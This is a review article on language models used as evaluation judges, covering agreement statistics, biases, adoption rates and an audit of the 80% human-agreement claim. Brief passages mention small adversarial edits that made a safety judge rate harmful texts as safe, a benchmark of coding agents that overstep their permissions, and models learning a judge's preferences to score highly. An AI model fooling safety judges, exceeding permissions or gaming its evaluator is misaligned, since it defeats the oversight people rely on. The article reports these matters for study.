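# Language models as shared judges: how far the evidence supports a common baseline for evaluation

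## What a shared judge is and how its agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that people prompt or train to score, label or compare outputs, usually those of other models. To test whether a new chatbot answers questions better than an older one, a developer can show a judge both sets of answers and count how often it picks the new chatbot's. Researchers also use judges to label datasets, screen text for harmful content and supply feedback for training new models. The usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. That study is also the source of the often-repeated claim that a strong judge agrees with people about 80% of the time.

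Judges became popular because the older methods suited chatbots badly. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, describe expert review as accurate but too slow and costly to keep pace with the tests that new models need. Cheaper automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, developed for translation and summarisation, score a text by how much its wording overlaps with a reference text. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, note that these metrics perform poorly on open-ended tasks. Word overlap is a poor guide to meaning. "They called off the meeting" and "organisers cancelled it" mean much the same but share no words, and "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" contradict each other but differ by only one word. Many questions that people ask chatbots also have no reference text.

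### From answer to verdict

The process starts with a candidate output, say a chatbot's reply to a question about tax. The evaluator pastes the question and the reply into a prompt template, which also holds the criteria and instructions on how to present the verdict. The model generates text in response, commonly a short explanation and then a verdict. An ordinary computer program, the parser, searches that text for the verdict and records it. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, condense the process into one line:

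E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the item under evaluation, C is the context (mostly the prompt template), ⊕ joins the two, P_LLM is the model's probability distribution over possible texts, and E is the resulting evaluation. Because the model draws its words from this distribution, the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs.

The default template of Zheng and colleagues asks the judge for an explanation, followed by a verdict of A, B, or C for a tie. It also tells the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The double brackets let a program find the verdict in the text. Without a set format, a program that searches for "Response 1 is better" would miss "The better one is response 1". Biskupski and Kleber tried four output formats on 37 models and dropped seven at that stage. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model at the time,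 sometimes left off a closing bracket, so they adjusted their parser to accept this.

Such failures can distort the results as well as reduce the number of verdicts. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, lost the verdicts on 30 of 210 answers. All 30 were answers to just three of the 15 questions, and two of those questions dropped out of the results entirely. An evaluator can prevent this by blocking the judge from producing any word that would break the required format, though Gu and colleagues warn that this constraint may degrade output quality.

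### Four judging formats

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to one question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer scoring, it receives one answer and assigns a number, often from 1 to 10. Pairwise comparison can detect small differences that scoring misses, but n systems make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for six systems and 4,950 for a hundred. Scoring takes less work when there are many systems. However, Zheng and colleagues expected scores to fluctuate more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes, which would make results from different years harder to compare.

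Scoring and pairwise comparison can also give different impressions of the same answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two small OpenAI models as judges 50 times on each of 29 closely matched pairs. The paired answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges regularly named a winner when they compared the answers directly. A pairwise win alone is therefore weak evidence that readers would notice a difference in quality.

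A rubric is a written list of criteria against which the judge scores an answer. In Zhu's rubrics, each science question came with ten checkable claims, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a YES or NO on whether the answer contained each one. Since every verdict concerns a single claim, the evaluator can see where the judge goes wrong. Haiku credited absent claims 10.4% of the time and missed present ones 0.1% of the time, so it was lenient, and some answers that should fail would reach a pass mark set on its scores.

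The last format gives the judge a reference answer. This helps most in subjects such as mathematics, where the judge may not work out the right answer while grading. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases without a reference and 3 of 20 with one, even though GPT-4 had written the reference itself beforehand. Evaluators often combine formats. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), for instance, the judge scores a student's solution using both a rubric and a reference answer.

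### The shared judgment baseline

A shared judgment baseline is a single judging procedure, with a specified model version, prompt and scoring rule, that different parties use as a common reference. It has three requirements, and a judge can meet any one of them without meeting the others.

Evaluators who share a judge have to use the same procedure as well as the same model. Biskupski and Kleber count each combination of model and prompt as a separate judge. Yagubyan's results support this, since rewording a prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. In *LLJ Cards*, a documentation template, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to record the model's version, the date of access, the settings, the prompt and how they compute the final score. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) found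 looser practice in three papers that tested judges for "fluency" on the same summarisation benchmark. One paper did not define fluency, another used its own definition, and the scales ran from 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100.

The procedure also has to stay fixed over time. Gu and colleagues point out that a company can change a closed model behind its API, the interface through which customers send it prompts. An evaluator who sends the same prompt a year later may be using a different judge without knowing it. Evaluators can avoid this by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping the file, but newer systems may produce answers that the older model cannot assess.

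Finally, the parties have to accept the verdicts. Acceptance depends on people and institutions, so it can't be established by measuring the judge. Competitors could reject every result from a company's judge because the company built it, even if the judge had been frozen for years and its prompt published. A research field could accept a popular judge even though its vendor replaces it every few months. Acceptance matters most where there is no answer key, as in the proposal for standardised AI referees on subjective questions.

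### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Evaluators normally check a judge against human reference labels, the human judgments on the same items. The simplest measure is raw agreement, or exact match, which is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts that share:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

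Here p_o stands for the raw agreement, and p_e for the share of items on which the two raters would match by luck alone. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) explains p_e, the agreement expected by chance, with coins. Suppose each rater ignores the answers and tosses a coin weighted to land on A as often as that rater really picks answer A. If one rater picks A with frequency a and the other with frequency b, the coins match with probability p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

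If two raters agree on 80 of 100 pairs and each picks A half the time, the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. If they still agree on 80 pairs but each picks A 80% of the time, p_e rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.12/0.32 = 0.375.

| | Each picks A 50% of the time | Each picks A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
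| Both pick A | 40 pairs | 70 pairs |
| Both pick B | 40 pairs | 10 pairs |
| They disagree | 20 pairs | 20 pairs |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| Agreement on B | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The last row shows the number of pairs on which both raters picked B, divided by the average number of B verdicts per rater. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend calculating agreement separately for each category like this when one label is uncommon. In the right-hand column, the raters agree on only half of their B verdicts, although their raw agreement is 80%.

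Published figures often resemble those in the left-hand column. Yagubyan's two judges agreed with each other on 76% of items, with a kappa of 0.51. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a judge with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. The review attributes the gap to one dominant category, but if the task had two labels, these numbers imply chance agreement of about 0.51, roughly what you would get if both labels were used equally often. With two labels, 80% raw agreement gives a kappa of about 0.6 even in this most favourable case.

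Raw agreement and kappa differ much more when labels are rare. Suppose a judge and a human each flag two of 100 outputs as violations, but not the same two. They agree on 96 outputs, but chance agreement is 0.961 and kappa is −0.02. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 against human labels on one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare types. The paper treats the low values largely as an artefact of rarity. The arithmetic supports this, but the low values still matter to a user who wants the judge to find violations, because high raw agreement on such data comes mostly from outputs that nobody would flag.

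### Rank correlation and the human ceiling

Some evaluators care only about order, for example which of five chatbots is best. Rank correlation compares two orderings, with 1 for identical order and −1 for reversed order. Spearman's coefficient uses the difference d between the two ranks of each item, and without ties it equals

r_s = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's coefficient counts pairs of items. With C pairs in the same order under both raters and D pairs in opposite order, it is

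τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

If a judge ranks five chatbots as people do except that it swaps the top two, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90 and Kendall's is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. A variant of Kendall's coefficient, τ_b, adjusts for ties, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) computes it separately for each question before averaging. Neither coefficient detects a uniform shift in scores, so a judge that scores every answer two points higher than people do has a perfect rank correlation with them, but with a fixed pass mark it can pass answers they would fail.

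None of these numbers has a natural threshold, so researchers compare them with the human ceiling, or how well humans agree with one another on the same task. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares the judge's kappa with the range of kappas among the five experts who labelled the items, with one kappa for each of the ten pairs of experts.

The comparison needs care because that study measures the judge's agreement with the experts' combined label, but the experts' agreement with one another. A combined label is usually less noisy than any one person's. Suppose three people each give the right one of two labels 80% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of them agree 68% of the time, but an equally accurate judge, also with independent errors, agrees with their majority vote 74% of the time and so appears to beat the ceiling. The choice of human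 reference can matter even more. The healthcare review describes one judge that reached 0.83 agreement when a match with at least one expert counted, and 0.51 against the majority of experts. A low ceiling is also a warning, because people who disagree widely may have had unclear instructions or a question with no single answer.

### Reliability, validity and bias

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when it judges the same thing again, and valid if its verdicts measure what they are supposed to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues draw on measurement theory from the social sciences to connect unreliability with random error and invalidity with systematic error.

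A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly reliable, because it returns the same verdict every time it is given the same prompt. But it has no validity, because it ignores the content of the answers. Raw agreement can hide this. If the answer people prefer comes first in 80% of the pairs, the judge agrees with people 80% of the time. Chance agreement is then also 80%, so kappa is zero. Swapping the two answers also reveals the fault, because the judge then picks the other answer.

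Other invalid judges would pass that test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge that always returns the same verdict to a thermometer stuck on one reading. They argue that a valid judge must change its verdict when, and only when, an edit alters the relevant quality. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At a setting where 94.5% of verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits, only 31.9% changed after edits that altered how far a claim overreached, so measuring consistency alone would have made the judges look much better than they were.

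Evaluators can measure a judge's reliability without human labels by running it repeatedly on the same answers. Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of repeated runs that depart from the most common verdict, and found an average of 13.6%. The experiment varied the order of the answers between runs, so some of those flips may come from order rather than chance. On average, a majority vote over 11 runs was enough to recover the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. Measuring validity requires labels or some other outside check. Zhu computed a standard internal-consistency coefficient of 0.522 from Haiku's verdicts alone, and error-free verdicts on the same answers gave 0.523. The coefficient mostly reflected the set of answers, so it could not have revealed the judge's mistakes.

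Repeated runs also do not correct systematic errors, three of which recur in the literature on judges. A judge with position bias tends to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. One with length bias tends to favour longer answers regardless of quality. A judge with self-preference tends to score its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than they deserve.

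## Whether a consensus exists: what researchers do and what they say

People who say there is a consensus on LLM judges may mean that researchers use them widely, that the judges match people well enough on some tasks, or that one fixed judge could serve as a common reference for parties who disagree. These are separate claims. A research group may use a judge because it cannot afford human graders, whatever it thinks of the verdicts. A judge that matches people well on summaries may still be unacceptable to some of those parties.

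There is strong evidence that language models are widely used as judges. Critics and supporters both accept that these judges work for some purposes, but they disagree about which ones and how much checking is enough. There is no comparable evidence or agreement to support a common reference.

### How many researchers use judges

The largest count covers research on natural language generation (NLG), the production of text by machine. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) collected 14,171 papers from the main programmes of four language-research conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three open-weight models answered four yes-or-no questions about each paper: whether it dealt with text generation, and whether it evaluated the output with automatic metrics, with LLM judges or with people. A majority vote settled each answer, and a fourth model checked the results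 for the remaining papers. The researchers then excluded classification tasks and tasks whose output a program can verify, and kept the 30 most common of the rest, which left 3,334 papers.

The share of these papers that used an LLM judge rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. The share that used human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the six years, so LLM judges are now more common than human evaluation.

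Language models coded the papers, so the count relies on the same kind of method it measures. Eleven researchers checked it by reading 110 randomly chosen papers, with two readers for each paper and a third to settle disagreements. The models' final answer on whether a paper used a judge matched the human answer for 95% of papers, while the two human readers agreed with each other on 89%. For whether a paper used human evaluation, the figures were 90% and 92%. The models found every paper that used a judge, but about one in six of the papers they flagged did not use one. The 46% may therefore be somewhat high, although the researchers later narrowed the set to 30 tasks, which removed many papers that the models had wrongly counted as text generation. An error of that size is too small to explain the rise from under 1%.

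The count provides little evidence about practice in companies, or in fields such as programming, where running the code often shows whether it works. Practice also differs within language research. Papers on machine translation hardly used language models as judges until 2025 and relied almost entirely on automatic metrics.

After adjusting for year, venue and task, Yang and colleagues found that papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to report human evaluation (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.41). They conclude that greater use of judges does not mean judges are replacing human evaluation. In question answering, however, human evaluation dropped sharply as judges spread. The regression cannot rule out replacement, since careful researchers may use more methods of every kind while others drop human evaluation. It does show that many researchers who use judges still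 think human evaluation is worth doing.

### How often they check the judge

A paper can use both a model judge and human raters without comparing them. If it reports the judge's scores for one set of answers and human scores for another, readers can't tell how well the two agree.

| Papers from 2020 to 2025 | Number | Share of all 3,334 papers | Share of papers with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used an LLM judge | 679 | 20.4% | 100% |
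| Used a judge and human evaluation | 433 | 13.0% | 63.8% |
| Compared the judge with people | 254 | 7.6% | 37.4% |

Among papers that used a language model as a judge, 37% compared it with people. Yang and colleagues emphasise a lower figure, fewer than 8%, which understates how often judges were checked because it counts all papers, and four-fifths of them used no judge. In 2025, 16% of all papers made the comparison, or roughly a third of those with a judge, so the rate of checking has changed little as use has grown.

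Even the 37% figure leaves out some legitimate evidence, because Yang and colleagues counted only comparisons made within the paper itself. A researcher might rely on a judge that someone else has already tested on the same criterion, which their proposed checklist allows where a public benchmark exists. However, many researchers skipped a comparison that would have taken almost no extra work. Of the 179 papers that used both methods without comparing them, 76% had used both on at least one shared criterion, so the researchers already had the numbers they needed.

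Where researchers did compare judges with human scores, the results depended on the criterion. In 70 hand-coded papers, the median correlations were moderately high for overall quality. For fluency and coherence they were near or below 0.4, with wide variation between studies. A researcher who validates a judge on overall quality therefore has little basis for trusting its separate fluency score.

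### The argument that adoption came too early

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted judges before properly testing them. They reviewed commonly cited papers, without running new experiments, and found four assumptions behind the use of judges: that models can stand in for people, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap.

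Researchers usually justify using a model in place of human judges by showing that its scores correlate with human scores, but this evidence is only as good as the human scores. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation that found undefined criteria and vague instructions. They also cite work showing that correlations can look too high when the human labels are uncertain. On contested subjects such as hate speech, disagreement between people can be worth recording, and a judge that returns one consistent label hides it. However, if human scores are too poor to validate a model judge, much of this argument also weakens the case for preferring human graders.

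The evidence on capability is more direct. Judges often apply a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt, and they confuse criteria, such as fluency and relevance. Asking for an explanation can bring their scores closer to people's, but the studies that found this did not test whether the explanation reflected how the model reached its verdict. In one experiment on safety judges, small changes to harmful texts led a judge to rate up to 100% of them as safe. These changes were deliberate attacks, so the error rate on ordinary text may be far lower. But developers who know which judge will rank their models have a reason to look for its weaknesses, so such results matter more when many parties share one judge.

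The objection to scale is that the judge may not be independent of the models it judges, and collecting more of its verdicts would not show whether they are fair. Developers use language models to write training data, give feedback during training and evaluate the result. If the same model or a closely related one does all three, the new model may learn the judge's preferences and receive high scores for matching them. Researchers call this preference leakage, and it increases with the similarity between the models.

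Chehbouni and colleagues accept that judges are generally cheaper than people, but they are concerned about how their use affects others, including through lost income for crowdworkers and the energy and water that the models consume. They compare judges with Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which researchers praised as cheap and scalable before the quality of its data declined. These are reasons to consider the consequences of using judges, but they do not show that a researcher with a fixed budget is wrong to think judges are cheaper.

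The paper's title is harsher than its conclusion, which is that judges could make evaluation more realistic and spare people from reading harmful material if researchers use them properly.

### The case for judges

Supporters can reply that the alternative to a model judge is often a word-overlap metric, hurried non-experts or no evaluation at all, not a perfect grader. The policy research organisation RAND compared several automated grading methods with non-expert human graders. In several cases, a model with a single rubric was at least as accurate as the people and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. This is good evidence for replacing non-experts on similar tasks, but it does not extend to specialists.

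Corrections can reduce some of the known biases. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tried nine corrections on five judge models. The best correction raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points for Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. For two other models, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the highest agreement of any combination of model and correction, 71% (kappa 0.549), at about a tenth of a cent per verdict. So the corrections are worth using, but they left a lot of disagreement.

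The major surveys present a similar view. Gu and colleagues organise theirs around how to build reliable judges, and Li and colleagues discuss the method's challenges alongside its opportunities. Both groups support the method in that they treat its faults as problems to solve, but, much like the critics, they do not treat its reliability as settled.

Supporters can also point out that much of the discouraging evidence comes from old models. In an earlier study also called *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues tested thirteen judges and found reasonable alignment with people only in the best and largest. Models have improved greatly since then, and a weak result from an early judge is little evidence of how a current one would perform. Old successes are also little evidence, because an evaluator who switches to a newer model has not yet measured how well it agrees with people.

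### What institutions advise

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part method for auditing judges that Google set out in October 2026. Google's stated reason for the method is that judges "are not objective arbiters of truth". First, users run the judge several times on the same output, since large swings in the score may mean the rubric is ambiguous. Second, they compare the judge's verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Third, they use more than one judge, either giving each criterion its own evaluator or running at least two different models on the same output.

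The correction for chance matters most when a judge is lenient. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre for educational technology at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 models used to check feedback recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. If a judge scored exactly 96% and 25%, and nine in ten items were valid, it would agree with the correct labels on about 89% of items while missing three-quarters of the bad ones. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.25. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) make the same criticism of raw agreement in *Reliability without Validity*, after auditing 21 judges.

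Google's developer documentation is just as cautious. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* tells users that they cannot trust a new judge until it consistently agrees with human judgment, and suggests a test set of 30 to 50 examples that people have rated. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* has them revise the prompt until the judge's verdicts match the human ratings, then try the judge on new inputs. A set of this size is enough to expose a bad prompt but too small to estimate agreement precisely. If a judge agrees with people on 40 of 50 new examples, the 95% confidence interval for its true agreement rate runs from about 67% to 89%.

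In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated testing. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, presents the practices as preliminary and voluntary. It does not mention LLM judges, but *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), an international document that builds on the draft, does. That document offers advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries, including the United States, and the European Union.

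The network accepts LLM judges with detailed rubrics where a program cannot verify the answer. It asks evaluators to validate each judge against human judgments on a representative sample, check it for bias and log its verdicts. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure qualities that a machine scores easily instead of the ones they meant to measure. It therefore recommends automated evaluation mainly as a complement to human review. Its advice mostly covers tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of how they tend to behave.

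Institutions agree less on how to improve a judge. Google favours a separate evaluator for each criterion, so that polished writing does not raise the score for accuracy. RAND found that splitting up the criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods. However, *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that judges become more lenient when they have to check many rules at once. In one example, a chatbot encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, found a violation when it checked the rule on regulated advice alone, but none when it checked a longer rulebook containing that rule. RAND tested accuracy, whereas Liao and colleagues tested consistency, and a stricter verdict is not always more accurate. Evaluators therefore have to test both separate and combined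 checks on their own task.

Advice to consult several models should also take into account how correlated their outputs are. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, an article from Amazon (Podkopaev, 2026), recommends giving less weight to highly correlated judges, because their agreement adds little new information.

All this advice implies conditional trust in model judges. Google and the international network presumably see some value in the method, since they explain how to use it, but both make human judgments the standard a judge has to meet. Researchers have also proposed formal tests of whether a judge meets that standard, such as the alternative annotator test for deciding whether a model can replace a human annotator. A user who follows the advice learns only whether a particular judge works for a particular task.

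### Whether anyone agrees on a common judge

The closest thing to official support for a common reference is the International Network's rule that evaluators should always use the same rubrics and graders when comparing models. This prevents differences between judges from being mistaken for differences between the models under test. But the rule applies only within a single comparison and lets whoever runs it choose the judge, and neither the network nor Google proposes one judge for everyone.

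Some public benchmarks, such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, already use an LLM judge to rank models. Their popularity shows that many developers find a common procedure convenient, but not that a developer who loses would accept the result in a dispute. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that preference leakage is especially common in benchmarks of this kind.

The parties would also have reason to argue over which judge to use. In Soumik's tests, Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. A developer whose chatbot writes long answers would gain from a Gemini judge and lose from Claude, so developers could have opposing interests in the choice even if each judge were perfectly consistent.

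Better documentation would make such a dispute easier to conduct. *LLJ Cards*, the template by Chehbouni and colleagues, consists of 45 questions on five cards, covering the context, the criteria, the trial stage, the final procedure and the evaluation of the judge. Two parties who filled it in could see whether they had used the same procedure. They would also have to say whose values the criteria embed, and whether anyone should be measuring the concept at all. The proposal shares its first author with the position paper, so it is not independent support for that paper's criticisms. The template rests on the principle that people should assess a tool for a particular purpose and audience. On that principle, a common judge for medical summaries might be defensible, but a single judge for every kind of evaluation would not be.

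Parties that agreed on a judge would need a plan for replacing it if it were withdrawn. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organisation, used automated scoring to test whether language models steer homebuyers by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other groups signed, identifies the possible withdrawal of the judge model as a significant operational problem because it would break the evaluation. The signatories ask NIST to call for documented procedures for replacing a judge. They add that people who inspected the raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

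## The claim of 80% agreement with people, and its re-examination in 2026

The claim that a strong judge agrees with people about 80% of the time comes from a 2023 experiment with GPT-4 as the judge. The figure is accurate but excludes every comparison that either the person or GPT-4 judged a tie. With ties included, agreement was about 66%. In 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 newer judges and found a wide gap between raw agreement and kappa. Roughly half of that gap comes from ties, although they attribute the gap to chance agreement.

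### How the 2023 study measured agreement

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, mathematics, coding and the humanities. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained to follow instructions.

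Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes in total on pairs of answers, without knowing which chatbots had written them. GPT-4 compared each pair twice, once in each order. The researchers counted a win only if it picked the same answer both times, and otherwise recorded a tie.

They also took 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better reply. The votes came from 2,114 internet addresses, and the visitors chose their own questions.

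Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They measured agreement among people the same way, but with two different people. They calculated each figure with all votes, then again with only the comparisons in which both judges picked a winner.

| Who is compared | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Comparisons left without ties |
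|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert, first question | 66% | 85% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and an expert, follow-up | 66% | 85% | 65% |
| Two experts, first question | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| Two experts, follow-up | 67% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-4 and an Arena visitor | 64% | 87% | 63% |

The well-known figure comes from the column that excludes ties. The paper's abstract gives it as "over 80% agreement" and doesn't mention the exclusion. Neither does LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), the blog post announcing the public release of the votes. Both also say that people agree with one another at the same level. This part of the claim holds up better, because GPT-4 matched the experts about as often as they matched each other, whether or not ties are counted.

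Excluding ties removes most of the disagreements between GPT-4 and the experts. On the first questions, they disagreed in roughly 460 of 1,343 comparisons. In about 330 of these, one side picked a winner and the other declared a tie. They picked opposite winners in only about 130. An evaluator who only wants to know how often the judge reverses a person's preference can reasonably use the 85% figure, but one who also needs the judge to recognise when two answers are equally good should use the 66%.

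Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look almost as good as strong ones. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on 87% of the Arena votes, GPT-3.5 on 83% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 on 84%. With ties included, the figures were 64%, 54% and 53%. The weaker judges changed their verdicts more often when the answers swapped places. Each changed verdict was counted as a tie and left out of the higher figures, which therefore hide much of the judges' position bias.

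Other features of the study probably raised agreement too. The experts were told to use the tie button sparingly. When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, the website showed the expert GPT-4's reasoning and offered a chance to change the vote. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to switch in 34%. If the switched votes replaced the originals, the agreement figures partly measure how well GPT-4 persuaded the experts.

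With ties excluded, agreement also varied with the chatbots being compared, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. A developer comparing two similar versions of a chatbot should therefore expect agreement closer to 70%.

Agreement between two individuals is a low standard for a judge, so Zheng and colleagues also estimated an upper limit by comparing individual experts with the experts' majority vote. Excluding ties, this limit was about 90%, so GPT-4's 85% left some room for improvement.

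### The biases that the 2023 study reported

The paper described several faults that people who quote the 80% figure often leave out. To make a deliberately hard test of position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the two answers were very similar. GPT-4 gave the same verdict for 65% of these pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. When they changed their verdicts, all three mostly favoured whichever answer came first. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its verdicts were consistent 98.8% of the time.

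To test for length bias, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the longer version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. The evidence of self-preference was weaker. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged its own answers than when people judged them, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher. But both models also favoured some other chatbots, and the researchers concluded that they had too little data to establish self-preference.

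### The 2026 audit

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026 from 21 judges made by nine providers. They used a single pairwise prompt and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. They switched off or sharply limited the judges' reasoning, so the results may understate what these models can do with more reasoning.

The audit used three benchmarks. It took 2,391 comparisons with human preferences from MT-Bench. JudgeBench has 350 items, including mathematics and coding problems, with labels based on objective correctness. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with an answer its creators marked as better and one they rejected. RewardBench's standard software always puts the better answer first, so "A" is always the correct label and kappa is zero for any judge that makes even one mistake. Norman and colleagues randomised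 the order to avoid this.

| Judge | MT-Bench raw agreement | MT-Bench kappa (rank) | JudgeBench raw agreement | JudgeBench kappa (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 (1) | 0.964 | 0.841 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 (2) | 0.956 | 0.875 (1) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 (5) | 0.664 | 0.283 (20) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 0.457 (7) | 0.812 | 0.606 (9) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.828 | 0.430 (17) | 0.868 | 0.715 (5) |

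The five judges' raw agreement differs by about two points on MT-Bench and by 30 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, looks nearly as good as the leaders on MT-Bench, but it is right only 66% of the time on JudgeBench, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. It ranks 15 places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench according to the paper's table of ranks, although the abstract gives the largest change as 14.

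Eleven of the 21 judges move at least four places in the ranking between benchmarks. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the top three on every benchmark. The paper's text also places Claude Opus 4.6 in the top three throughout, but in the table that model ranks fourth on RewardBench, 0.001 behind third place.

These changes in rank exaggerate how much the judges differ on MT-Bench. All 21 kappas lie between 0.376 and 0.511, and the average gap between neighbouring ranks is less than 0.01. With 2,391 comparisons, sampling error is around ±0.03, so the fifth-ranked judge is hard to tell from the thirteenth. Kappa varies much more on JudgeBench, from 0.271 to 0.875. The benchmarks differ mainly in how well they separate good judges from poor ones, which MT-Bench does badly.

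On JudgeBench, kappa rose across three generations of OpenAI models, from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, the same models scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457, so a researcher who used only that benchmark would conclude that OpenAI's judges had hardly improved.

### Position, repetition and length

Norman and colleagues showed the models each MT-Bench pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. This position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. If Qwen favours the first answer, 0.192 means it picks that answer 69% of the time. Models from the same company can differ greatly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.125.

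The two judges with the worst position bias, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also the two most repeatable on MT-Bench. The agreement between their verdicts across repeated runs was 0.992 and 0.988, where 1 is perfect. A developer who checked only whether verdicts were stable would have chosen these two judges.

Repeatability also depends on the settings. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, let their judges choose words with some randomness and found much lower repeatability on MT-Bench. The most stable of their three judges, Qwen 3 32B, scored 0.563 and gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of items. In a separate test on summaries, turning off the randomness left its accuracy almost unchanged at 79.2%, while a majority vote over three random runs raised it to 80.6%. Parties who share a judge can get stable verdicts by setting the temperature to zero, but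 this probably won't make them more accurate.

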